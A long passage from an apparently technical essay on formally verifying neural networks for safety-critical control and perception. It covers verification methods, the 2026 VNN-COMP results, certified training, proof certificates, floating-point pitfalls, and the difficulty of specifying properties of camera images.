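The unit is on when $a = 1$ and off when $a = 0$. Solvers begin by also letting $a$ take fractional values. Adding the last two inequalities then eliminates $a$ and leaves $2h_2 \le x_1 - x_2 + 1$, which is the line from before and gives the same bound of −0.5. To get a tighter bound, the solver has to branch on $a$.

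Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers translate the network and the negation of the property into one logical formula and search for values that make it true. If none exist, the property holds. For the example, the formula would include "$h_2 = 0$ or $h_2 = x_1 - x_2$" and "$y < -0.25$". The solver NeuralSAT records combinations of on and off units that lead to a contradiction, so it can skip every later branch containing them.

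Reachable-set methods follow the whole set of possible values through the network. A common way to describe the set is a zonotope, which, as *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) explains, consists of a centre and a list of directions, along each of which one may move by any amount between −1 and 1. In the example, $x_1 = 0.5 + 0.5e_1$ and $x_2 = 0.5 + 0.5e_2$, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are those amounts. A linear layer transforms such a set exactly. A nonlinear one needs a linear approximation plus an allowance for the error, which becomes a new direction $e_3$. The output is then

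$$y = 0.75 + 0.25e_1 + 0.75e_2 - 0.25e_3$$

and its lowest value is −0.5 yet again. Every undecided unit adds a direction, so the description grows with the network. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, notes that tools can limit the number of directions at the cost of precision. Star sets, another description, can be exact if the tool splits the set at every undecided unit, which brings back the doubling.

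*Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviews 46 peer-reviewed studies from 2020 to mid-2025 and classifies each by its main method. Twelve use reachable sets or related over-approximations, 11 use SMT, and 4 use mixed-integer or integer programming. Another 9 use model checking, which explores the states of a simplified model of the system. Seven use runtime verification, and shielding, barrier functions and statistical risk bounds have one study each. A shield corrects a learning agent's unsafe actions as it runs, so at least eight studies, the seven on runtime verification and the one on shielding, are about cages or something close to them.

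Sixteen of the studies concern learned controllers and policies, and only five are classed as perception. The review found a gap in work on large, complex networks. Most evaluations used only small benchmarks, and there was little real-world validation. The review searched four libraries and excluded preprints, so it underrepresents the most recent work.

### What the verifiers solved in 2026

The best public measure of what verifiers can do is the annual competition VNN-COMP. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Whoever proposes a benchmark (a set of related instances) chooses its time limits, which should total no more than six hours. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and nothing for "unknown". It loses 150 points for a wrong verdict, which some tools did return. The organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal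 cost and scale the results so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points.

The 2026 regular track had 3,373 instances across 24 benchmarks, each with votes from at least half of the participants, up from 16 benchmarks the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). α,β-CROWN won, as it has every year since 2021, solving 3,164 instances, or 94 per cent. Vibecheck, written largely by an AI model, came second with 3,108. PyRAT, which uses zonotopes, was third with 2,679, and NeuralSAT was fourth with 2,637.

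Verifiers solved 94 per cent of the instances, but this does not mean they can prove 94 per cent of safety requirements. One reason is that 1,182 of the 3,164 solved instances are counterexamples, in which the tool showed that the property was false. Counterexamples help engineers find faults, but they do not help to justify removing a cage.

The instances were also not drawn from any defined population, so a different selection would have given a higher or lower percentage with the same tools. Nearly a third of them, 1,080, come from a single benchmark of tiny text classifiers. Some are artificial, like the disguised puzzles. For several image benchmarks, the proposers removed the properties that a simple method could prove, which makes the rest harder than average, and for some they also removed most of those that an attack could refute. In another benchmark, they deliberately included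 instances that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds.

SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline entry, runs an attack, then computes CROWN bounds with and without tuned slopes, and never branches. It solved 1,551 instances, with 1,007 counterexamples (85 per cent of the winner's total) and 544 proofs (27 per cent of the winner's total). Counterexamples were apparently easier to find than proofs, most of which needed more powerful methods.

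### How large is too large?

The benchmarks cover a wide range of sizes, as this selection from Ladner and colleagues shows.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 |
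| Image generators (cGAN) | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 21 |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 |

The difficulty of a proof depends mainly on how many units remain undecided, which depends on $X$ as much as on the network. The number of parameters is a poor guide. In the worked example, if $x_1$ ran only from 0.6 to 1 and $x_2$ only from 0 to 0.5, the second unit would always be on and intervals could follow it without any line. A small enough $X$ has the same effect on a network of any size. In some of the VGG-16 properties, a single pixel varies while the other 50,000 or so stay fixed. The image generators have only five inputs, all confined to small ranges.

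Verifying a network against changes to even a few pixels can be difficult if any pixels in the image may change. In an image of 28 by 28 pixels, there are about 2.4 trillion ways to choose five. *FocusBranch* (2026) used branch and bound to prove 2,799 of 3,189 candidate properties (87.8 per cent), with a limit of half an hour each for most instances. The properties covered changes to up to six pixels, and the share proved was 99.8 per cent for three pixels and 98.8 per cent for four.

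Memory also limits the size of the network, because the graphics processor must hold the bounds as well as the weights. Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 units and 4,096 inputs, whose weights alone take about 4 gigabytes. Computing CROWN bounds for it took 27 gigabytes at the peak, and splitting the work between two processors halved the amount on each. They also found that once branching begins, most of the memory goes to the tuned slopes, which are stored for every undecided unit. Spreading the weights over more machines, the usual remedy in training, therefore helps less than one might hope.

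The pendulum and car-following controllers are well within the size that can be verified, since both are smaller than the collision-avoidance networks in the table. SMIRK's pedestrian detector has fewer parameters than VGG-16, but any of the 361,000 pixels from its camera can change between frames. The competition's object detector reads 52-by-52-pixel images, and its proposers had to replace most of the original network with a much smaller one to make verification feasible.

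### Training a network so that a proof succeeds

Engineers can also change the network to make it easier to verify. Suppose the worked example used $y = h_1 - 0.25h_2$. The interval bound would then be exactly −0.25, and the method that needs the least computation would prove the property at once. But the new network computes a different function. For the input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$, the original network gives 0 and the new one gives 0.75. If 0 is the correct output, the change makes the network easier to verify but less accurate for this input.

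Certified training makes this trade on a large scale. Most of the work concerns image classifiers and local robustness, the property that the decision stays the same for all inputs within a set distance of a given one. For images, the distance is usually a radius $\varepsilon$ by which every colour value may change at once. A radius of 2/255 means two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. (Whether this has much to do with safety on the road is a separate matter.) Ordinary training adjusts the network to reduce a loss $L$, a measure of how wrong its answers are. Certified training also computes $L_{\mathrm{ver}}$, the worst loss that the bounds allow anywhere within the radius, and in its basic form reduces the mixture

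$$\kappa\, L + (1 - \kappa)\, L_{\mathrm{ver}}$$

where $\kappa$ typically falls from 1 towards 0 as training goes on. Oddly, the best current methods compute $L_{\mathrm{ver}}$ with intervals, the loosest bounds of all. They can get away with it because training reshapes the network until loose bounds are good enough.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved local robustness. Ladner and colleagues report it for six state-of-the-art networks. The test images come from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, had a limit of 1,000 seconds per image and was run on 10,000 images for each network.

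| Images and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

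Ordinary training gets well over 90 per cent of CIFAR-10 right, so these results show a drop in standard accuracy, which grows steeply with the radius. At 8/255, the network misclassifies more than four in ten unperturbed images.

Timeouts explain only part of the gap between accuracy and certified accuracy. For 17.5 per cent of the images at 2/255, the normal network is correct but the verifier has no proof of robustness. The verifier ran out of time on 6.58 per cent, so for the other 11 per cent or so it found a nearby image that the network gets wrong. At 8/255, the gap is 21.7 points, and timeouts explain only 1.34 of them. Even a perfect verifier could not raise certified accuracy above 37 per cent at 8/255, because the network is fragile on the rest.

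For the wide network at 2/255, however, the verifier seriously limits what can be established. The network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28 to 74.61 per cent, while that of the normal network lies between 66.04 and 72.62 per cent, so these figures don't show which of the two is more robust.

Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 timed out, using 832 hours of computing. A longer time limit might not help much. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, cut the limit from 1,000 seconds to 100 on CIFAR-10. For one leading method at 2/255, total verification time fell from 1,311 hours to 208, and the best trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy stayed the same.

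However, much of the progress reported in recent years shrank once they tuned every method with equal care. At larger radii they found only marginal improvement since researchers first used intervals for certified training, although newer methods do better at small radii. They also point out that researchers commonly use the test images to choose a method's settings. Choosing the settings on separate images gave worse results in every comparison, so published certified accuracies are probably somewhat too high.

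### Transformers

In the networks discussed so far, the weights are fixed numbers, so each unit's sum is linear in its inputs. A transformer, the design behind language models, also multiplies together quantities computed from the input. Its attention step does this to compare every part of the input with every other part, and a function called softmax then turns the results into shares that add up to 1. Bounding a function's graph with one straight line above and one below is no longer enough, and the approximation errors multiply.

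The two vision transformers in the competition have only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed them, kept them shallow and narrow because larger ones are so hard to verify. The two models classify about 60 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the properties use a perturbation radius of 1/255.

Research has moved on to larger models, with weaker results. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early language model. Among other things, it examines whether a given attention component keeps attending most to the same word when the input changes slightly. The changes apply to the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. By the paper's own calibration, a radius of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest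 other word, so the set $X$ contains only one real sentence.

For the first layer, Zhang and colleagues derive the bounds mathematically. For deeper layers and the whole model, they estimate the approximation error from samples and multiply it by a safety factor, which is 2 for GPT-2. They searched 450 cases for a counterexample and found none. But a sample can miss the worst case, so by the definition of soundness used here, the bounds that rely on sampling are well-tested estimates, not proofs. A purely mathematical error bound could replace the sampled estimate, but on a small test model it was at least 75 times larger, so using it would probably eliminate most of the results.

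Other groups are working on the same problem. Ladner and colleagues list ZonoGPT, a 2026 project by NeuralSAT's developers that aims to describe sets of values inside large GPT models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies zonotopes to language models and notes that tools for large networks usually give up completeness to stay sound. A sound but incomplete tool provides acceptable evidence when it succeeds, but it is unclear how often one will succeed on large transformers for a set $X$ that matters in practice.

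### Guarantees that hold with high probability

Some methods avoid the inside of the network altogether, which makes them usable at almost any size. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and takes a vote. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses typical settings. It takes 100 noisy copies to pick the leading class and 10,000 more to estimate how often that class wins. From this it computes $p$, a cautious lower limit on the winning share, and the radius

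$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\sigma = 0.25$ is the strength of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Within a distance $R$ of the input, the vote cannot change. If $p$ is 0.99, the radius is 0.58. If $p$ is below one half, the method abstains.

Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.25 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by about 1.15/255, so these radii are similar in size to those of certified training.

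The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to the original network. A car that relied on it would have to run the network many times on noisy copies of every camera image and act on the majority result. This computation is a more serious obstacle than the risk of error, which arises because $p$ is estimated from a sample. At the error level of 0.001 used here, up to one certificate in 1,000 may be wrong. That rate looks high beside a target of $10^{-7}$ per hour, but it is easy to lower. If all 10,000 copies agree, lowering the error level to one in a billion only shrinks the radius from 0.80 to 0.72.

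Conformal prediction offers a weaker kind of guarantee. NNV, one of the tools in the competition, uses it for networks that are too large for its other methods. In its simplest form, one runs the network on $n$ randomly drawn inputs, measures how far each output strays from an expected value, and notes the largest deviation. The probability that the next input, drawn in the same way, strays further is at most

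$$\frac{1}{n + 1}$$

With 999 inputs, that is one in 1,000. To get down to one in ten million, one needs about ten million inputs.

This conformal bound holds for a network of any size and rests on very few assumptions. But it describes typical inputs and leaves open what happens on the rare ones that exceed it. The bound can be correct even if a particular input inside $X$ makes the network fail every time. Smoothing, by contrast, covers every input within its radius, apart from the chance of an unlucky sample. As evidence for removing a cage, a conformal bound should therefore be grouped with testing. A stricter safety target requires proportionally more inputs, and they have to come from the same conditions the system will meet in use.

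## Can the proof be trusted for the system that is actually deployed?

A neural-network verifier proves a property of a function $f$ over the real numbers, but the car runs a compiled program on a chip, with weights that engineers have converted from the training software and may later replace. An output check is redundant only if the proof also holds for that program. A bug in the verifier can also produce a "proof" of a false property.

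### How often verifiers are wrong

*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, says that verifiers have more than 20,000 lines of code and mentions multiple reports of soundness bugs. Unlike a counterexample, a claimed proof usually comes with no evidence that others can check.

The 2026 verification competition gives some idea of the error rate. These results, from Ladner and colleagues, cover seven of the 13 tools.

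| Tool | Proofs credited | Counterexamples credited | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 254 | 0 | 955 |

The penalties are for "incorrect results (or missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample. This category combines a dangerous mistake, declaring a false property proved, with a fairly harmless one, reporting that a property is false without supplying a valid counterexample. Agate's developer, for instance, blames part of its result on a last-minute bug in the code that processes counterexamples. NeuralSAT received 86 of its 94 penalties on the benchmark of tiny text classifiers, and the published totals don't show which mistake it made there. nnenum received 54 of its 58 on the same benchmark,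 so a quirk of that benchmark may have contributed to both tools' penalties.

In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the specification's limits by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it with an input just outside the permitted set, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the input had to satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers ran the network on it with a fixed version of one inference library. If the output met the conditions for a counterexample only to within $10^{-4}$, the tool still got its points, but the organisers did not use the result to penalise tools that had claimed a proof.

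On most benchmarks nobody knows the correct answers in advance, but the proposer of the 100 encoded 3-SAT problems knew which half had a solution. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Vibecheck, got all 100 right, while the minimal baseline SuperSimple received 14 penalties. SoundnessBench, proposed by the α,β-CROWN team, contains properties with deliberately hidden counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find. Of its 60 instances, α,β-CROWN refuted 45, proved 14 and received its only penalty on the remaining one. NeuralSAT received eight penalties.

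Elsewhere, a false proof goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox samples inputs and searches for extreme outputs, and its developer describes its claims of proof as unsound. The competition still credited it with 204 proofs. Another tool, ACT, claimed to prove all 200 properties of the small vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 of them. ACT may have a better method for transformers, or some of its proofs may be false. The benchmark can't show which, because its proposers had removed the properties that an attack could refute, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. A low number of penalties is therefore only weak evidence that a verifier is sound.

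### A verifier written by an AI model

Vibecheck came second with no penalties. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The university's older verifier, nnenum, had 58 penalties and solved fewer than half as many instances. These results give no evidence that an AI-written verifier is less reliable than the others.

They also do not establish that it is reliable. Many of the benchmarks come from earlier years, so developers can run their tools on them repeatedly and fix any problems. The tools could perform worse on a manufacturer's own network.

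Verifiers that are easy to build make it more practical for a manufacturer to require two tools to agree. But Vibecheck combines the same methods as its competitors (zonotopes, star sets, tuned slopes and branch and bound), and like several of them it relies on the commercial solver Gurobi, so two such tools could share an error. If a model can write a verifier in two months, careful human review of the code may well take longer than writing it, so it would be better not to have to trust the code at all.

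### Proofs that a small program can check

According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), proving a mature verifier correct is close to infeasible. Instead, the verifier can output its proof for a separate program, the proof checker, to confirm. This helps only if the checker is much simpler than the verifier and gives strong guarantees of its own.

The two-input network from the previous section, with output $y = h_1 - h_2$, is small enough to show what such a written proof, or certificate, contains. A counterexample to its property would need $y < -0.25$. The certificate records the split into two cases, with the second unit on or off, and a list of multipliers for each. With the unit on, $y = 2x_2$. The certificate multiplies the input limit $x_2 \ge 0$ by 2 and the condition for a counterexample by 1, and the sum is

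$$2\,(-x_2) + 2x_2 \;<\; -0.25, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad 0 < -0.25$$

With the unit off, $y = x_1 + x_2$. All the multipliers are 1, and the sum is

$$(-x_1) + (-x_2) + (x_1 + x_2) \;<\; -0.25$$

which is the same impossible statement. The checker does these sums, confirms that the variables cancel, and confirms that the two cases cover both states of the unit. How the verifier found the split and the multipliers doesn't matter. A result from 1902, Farkas' lemma, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear conditions has no solution, so every correctly settled case has a certificate.

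Checking one case takes little work. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), the time grows in proportion to the number of nonzero entries in the conditions and the length of the fractions. The checker can avoid rounding errors by using exact fractions.

The number of cases is the bigger problem. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), which introduced certificates for the verifier Marabou, notes that a method that always produced short certificates would settle whether NP equals coNP, a major open question in complexity theory. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that certificates may take a lot of memory even for small networks. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents a method for removing steps that the final argument never uses,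 which shrinks certificates by 37 to 82 per cent and cuts checking time by 30 to 88 per cent.

The proof checkers have improved too. Marabou's original checker was part of Marabou itself, and its arithmetic was subject to rounding, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025). In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) wrote a replacement in Imandra, a language for both writing programs and proving them correct. The new checker is still limited to small networks because it doesn't support some basic optimisations that verifiers use.

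*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier, built on Marabou, that writes certificates in Alethe, a standard format for logic solvers, so that an existing checker, Carcara, can read them. Nobody has proved Carcara correct, but it uses exact arithmetic and is much smaller than the verifier. Users can also translate Alethe proofs for Isabelle, a proof assistant with a small trusted core. More than 99 per cent of the certificates passed. In one case the verifier reported a false property as proved, and the certificate helped identify the steps that could have caused the error.

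PICID's certificates do not cover preprocessing, in which the verifier simplifies the network and the property before the search begins. A bug there could produce a valid certificate for the wrong problem. Daggitt (2026) explains why it is impractical to write the network itself into a proof assistant such as Lean and do everything there, which would otherwise be the obvious remedy. Even small modern networks have tens of millions of parameters, enough to crash the proof assistant, and PyTorch, the usual training software, has more than 3,500 types of operation. A controller as small as the car-following network might avoid the size problem.

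Work presented at the programming conference SPLASH (2025) addresses another possible source of error, the verifier's mathematical rules. It aims to automate the proof that these rules are sound, which experts would otherwise do by hand for every new method. The code that applies the rules could still contain bugs.

Isac and colleagues count only a handful of verifiers that produce certificates. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring certificates in the competition as a longer-term goal.

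### Real numbers and computer numbers

Even a certificate checked in exact arithmetic is a theorem about real numbers. Computers mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits. Single precision, a common format for neural networks, keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits, so 1 + 0.00000001 gives 1.

Rounding can break a property proved for the two-input network. Over the real numbers, $y$ is never less than $x_2$, since it equals $2x_2$ in one case and $x_1 + x_2$ in the other. But if $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.00000001$, then $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ both round to 1 in single precision. The computed output is $1 - 1 = 0$, which is less than $x_2$ by a hundred-millionth. The property that $y$ is at least −0.25 still holds, because its margin is much larger than the rounding error.

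Much larger errors are possible when big numbers cancel. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example

$$2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$$

The exact value of $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ is 1. Single precision gives 0 when adding from left to right, because $2^{24} + 1$ needs 25 binary digits and single precision keeps only 24. Double precision gives 1, and so does single precision if the two large numbers cancel first. The result therefore depends on the number format and the order of addition, and inference software often chooses that order for speed.

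Szász and colleagues used this effect to build networks for recognising handwritten digits whose behaviour depends on the computer they run on. With the same weights, one network classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly in one number format and 0.11 per cent in the other. Another switched between these two accuracies on the same graphics processor when the number of images processed at once changed from one to ten. Szász and colleagues then tested eight verifiers in ten set-ups, and every set-up missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of four tests. More precise arithmetic in the verifier would not have helped, because the verifier would still have been analysing the real-number function.

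These networks contain deliberately planted weights. A manufacturer that trains its own network is unlikely to produce such weights by accident, but one that downloads a pretrained network can't rule them out. Verification can also fail on ordinary networks. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, efficiently found inputs to a pretrained network that disproved a complete verifier's robustness claims. Ordinary rounding errors can flip a decision only when it is nearly tied, so a safety margin is a natural defence.

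How large the margin must be depends on the network. If a program adds $n$ numbers $s_1, \dots, s_n$, a standard bound on its error is approximately

$$(n-1)\,u \sum_i |s_i|$$

where $u = 2^{-24}$ for single precision. It holds for every order of addition. For 50 terms no larger than 1, as in a layer the size of those in the car-following network, the error is at most about 0.00015. Later layers can magnify it, so the verifier has to carry the allowance through the network, much as it carries intervals. Even so, a small controller that has to brake at a level of 0.5 could probably afford to be proved safe at 0.51. For Szász and colleagues' three-term example, the allowance comes to about 4. No proof that the sum is positive could absorb that, so the planted weights would give themselves away.

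The same bound is too loose to be useful for large networks. The image classifier VGG-16 has units that add up about 25,000 terms. If each term can be as large as 1, the allowance for one such unit is about 37. Szász and colleagues instead recommend fixing the number format and the exact order of operations in the deployed system and having the verifier follow both.

### From the trained network to the program in the car

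Many manufacturers also compress the network through quantization so that it fits on a cheaper chip. Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest of a small set of values, often 256. If the weights lie between −2 and 2, the permitted values are about 0.016 apart, and rounding changes a weight by up to 0.008. In a unit with 50 inputs between 0 and 1, these changes can add up to 0.39, thousands of times the rounding error above. A proof about the original network is then of little use, so engineers have to verify the quantized network.

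Quantization can also help. Integers add up to the same total in any order, as long as the total fits in the available digits, so a network that uses only integers avoids the ordering problem. Szász and colleagues mention the related fixed-point format as a route to verification that holds in practice. But a quantized network may still be hard to verify, and the property may no longer hold. The competition included traffic-sign classifiers with nearly all their weights reduced to +1 or −1. No tool proved any of the 45 robustness properties, and α,β-CROWN refuted 36 of them.

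The inference library, which carries out the network's arithmetic, and the compiler, which turns source code into instructions for the chip, may each rearrange the calculation. Some libraries replace the sums in image-processing layers with faster formulas that give the same result only in exact arithmetic, so a bound that covers every order of addition no longer applies.

Proofs about ordinary software now take much less human work. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a project with Anthropic's partner Theorem in which the model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after first fixing bugs in them. By comparison, verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. One of the new proofs shows that single-threaded test programs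 built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

Replacing an output check would require a stronger theorem, one showing that the program performs the network's arithmetic in the order and number format the verifier assumed. This looks achievable for the car-following network. Its program needs little more than a few loops of multiplication and addition, and CompCert, a C compiler, comes with a proof that the compiled code behaves as the source code prescribes. The proof would be much harder for a camera network that needs a graphics processor, because far more software is involved in computing the result. The same tools could also be applied to the large body of software beneath the cage on Nesti and colleagues' rover, which would strengthen the case for keeping such a cage as much as the case for removing it.

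All of this evidence applies to only one set of weights. The manufacturer has to run the verifier again after any retraining, however slight. The car can enforce this by computing a checksum of the weights at start-up and running the network only if the checksum matches a version that has a proof.

### What the hardware can still do

A checksum of the weights at start-up cannot detect a memory fault that occurs ten minutes later. In single precision, a weight of 0.5 becomes about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$ if one particular bit flips. Some verifiers, including NNV, can prove that a property still holds under small changes to the weights, but no useful network would tolerate a change this large.

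Engineers have established defences against such faults. Error-correcting memory repairs single flipped bits. For faults in the processor, two chips can run the same program while a comparator checks that their results agree. The comparator is a runtime monitor, but it is much simpler than a safety cage because it compares bits and needs no rule about headway or pedestrians. It works best if both chips always give exactly the same result when neither is faulty, so a fixed order of operations helps here as well as in the proof. A watchdog timer is also necessary because the theorem about $f$ contains no deadline, and a correct motor command for the pendulum could be useless if it arrives a second late.

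When the two chips disagree, the comparator cannot determine which is right, and when the watchdog timer expires, there is no command to use. The car must still respond safely in both cases, so the manufacturer may have to keep the fallback even if a proof makes the output check redundant.

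## What can be specified and proved about a function that reads camera images?

Every proof described so far starts from a written specification. A specification for SMIRK's pedestrian detector would have to state which combinations of 361,000 pixel values show a pedestrian. *Generate and Verify* (2020) considers this impossible to specify in a form that a verifier could use. The problem applies to images in general. *CAMUS* (2019) points out that any grid of colour values is technically an image, but few of these grids make sense, and nobody can describe which ones.

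*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) finds that defining a pedestrian by parts, such as a head above a torso with arms and legs attached, doesn't solve the specification problem, because "leg" and "torso" are as hard to define over pixels as "pedestrian". If engineers had a formula for pedestrians, they could run it in the car and would hardly need a trained network.

Some images don't even have a clear correct answer. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, define the error rate of a network in a way that amounts to

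$$G = \sum_x O(x)\,[\,f(x) \ne t(x)\,]$$

where $O(x)$ is the probability that image $x$ comes up in use, $t(x)$ is the true answer, and the bracket is 1 when the network is wrong and 0 otherwise. Part of this error remains even for the best possible classifier, because people label some images differently. Engineers can estimate $G$ from a sample, since a person can supply $t(x)$ for one image at a time. A proof would need $t$ as a formula.

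### What local robustness is worth

*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) observes that research has largely turned to properties that need no description of a set of images, such as local robustness. For an image $x$ and a radius $\varepsilon$, a network is locally robust if

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon$$

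The formula refers only to one image and the network's own output for it. This makes the property easy to state, but it is of little use on its own. A detector that outputs "no pedestrian" for everything satisfies it for every image and every radius. If a network misclassifies a child as a bollard, a proof of local robustness shows only that it will make the same error on all slightly altered versions of the image.

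Certified accuracy partly solves this problem because it also requires the output to match the label. But if 99 per cent of the test images show an empty road, the detector that always outputs "no pedestrian" has a certified accuracy of 99 per cent. The manufacturer would therefore have to report certified accuracy separately for the images with pedestrians, on which this detector scores zero.

Local robustness also covers very little of what a moving camera sees. At a sharp edge, where the brightness jumps from 0 to 255, shifting the picture sideways by 3 per cent of a pixel changes a pixel's value by about 8 steps, which is the largest radius in the certified-training results. The next frame from a moving car will therefore nearly always lie outside the set that the proof covers. A much larger radius would include that frame, but also countless noise patterns that no camera produces. Durand,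 Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, argue that the bounds then become too loose to prove robustness. Local robustness does protect against faint sensor noise and small deliberate changes, but only on the images somebody has checked.

Other properties replace the radius with a set of images more relevant to driving or flying. The 2026 verification competition included small versions of several such properties, and Ladner and colleagues report these results for the winner, α,β-CROWN.

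| Property | Input values that vary | Proved | Refuted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera movement in a room (MetaRoom) | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 100 |
| Aircraft taxiing, generated images | 4 | 59 | 1 | 60 |
| Distance to a vehicle, generated images | 5 | 8 | 12 | 21 |
| Slanted digits, generated images | 8 | 64 | 8 | 72 |
| Reduced object detector (YOLO) | 8,112 | 66 | 0 | 72 |
| Traffic-sign detector (CCTSDB) | 2 | 11 | 28 | 39 |
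| Collins Aerospace network | 1.2 million | 0 | 6 | 6 |

### Moving the camera

The MetaRoom networks have 466,000 to 7.4 million parameters and recognise objects in 32-by-56-pixel images of indoor scenes. The benchmark's designers had a dense three-dimensional scan of each scene, so they could compute what the camera would see from a slightly different position. They recorded the lowest and highest value each pixel takes as the camera moves, and the verifier has to cover every combination of values within those limits.

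The 93 proofs are limited because they cover camera movements of only about 10 micrometres or turns of about 0.00025 degrees. A car at 10 metres per second travels 10 micrometres in a microsecond. If each proof reaches 10 micrometres in either direction, covering one metre of a single straight line through a single scene takes 50,000 proofs. Six of the properties are false even for these small movements, although the counterexamples may be combinations of pixel values that no camera position would produce.

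Durand and colleagues, who work at the aircraft maker Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence, can handle movements on a useful scale if the camera looks at a flat surface, such as a traffic sign, a road marking or a runway. One view of a flat surface determines the view from any other position, as long as nothing gets in the way. Suppose the camera turns sideways by an angle $\psi$. The pixel in the middle of the new picture then shows what used to be

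$$F \tan \psi$$

pixels to the side, where $F$ is the focal length measured in pixels. With $F = 500$, a turn of one degree shifts the middle of the picture by nearly nine pixels.

As the camera turns, light and dark parts of the surface pass through each pixel, and its value $G(\psi)$ goes up and down. To bound this value, the method computes it at a few angles and works out the steepest rate $L$ at which it can change. Between two angles $a$ and $b$, the value cannot exceed

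$$\frac{G(a) + G(b)}{2} + \frac{L\,(b - a)}{2}$$

If the value is 0.2 at both ends of an interval of 0.4 degrees and changes by at most 0.5 per degree, it cannot exceed 0.3 in between. When the bound is too loose, the program splits the interval. The verifier receives linear bounds that depend on the angle, so it keeps some of the information that all the pixels move together.

With this method, Durand and colleagues proved that 76 per cent of the handwritten digits they tested stay correctly classified for turns of up to one degree. The share fell to 25 per cent at five degrees and to zero at ten. They also tested a classifier that tells a pilot whether the runway is in view. The proof succeeded for only 16 per cent of its test images for movements of up to 10 centimetres, and for 1 per cent for turns of up to one degree. Nobody had trained this classifier for robustness, so such training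 could raise these shares. For networks that read traffic signs, the proof succeeded on no image for any of six kinds of movement of up to five degrees or one metre.

The method doesn't cover a camera driving past a pedestrian, because a pedestrian is not flat. It can cover a camera that only rotates in place, because rotation does not change which objects block others from view. The proof still starts from a single photograph and the label someone gave it.

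### Letting a generator draw the images

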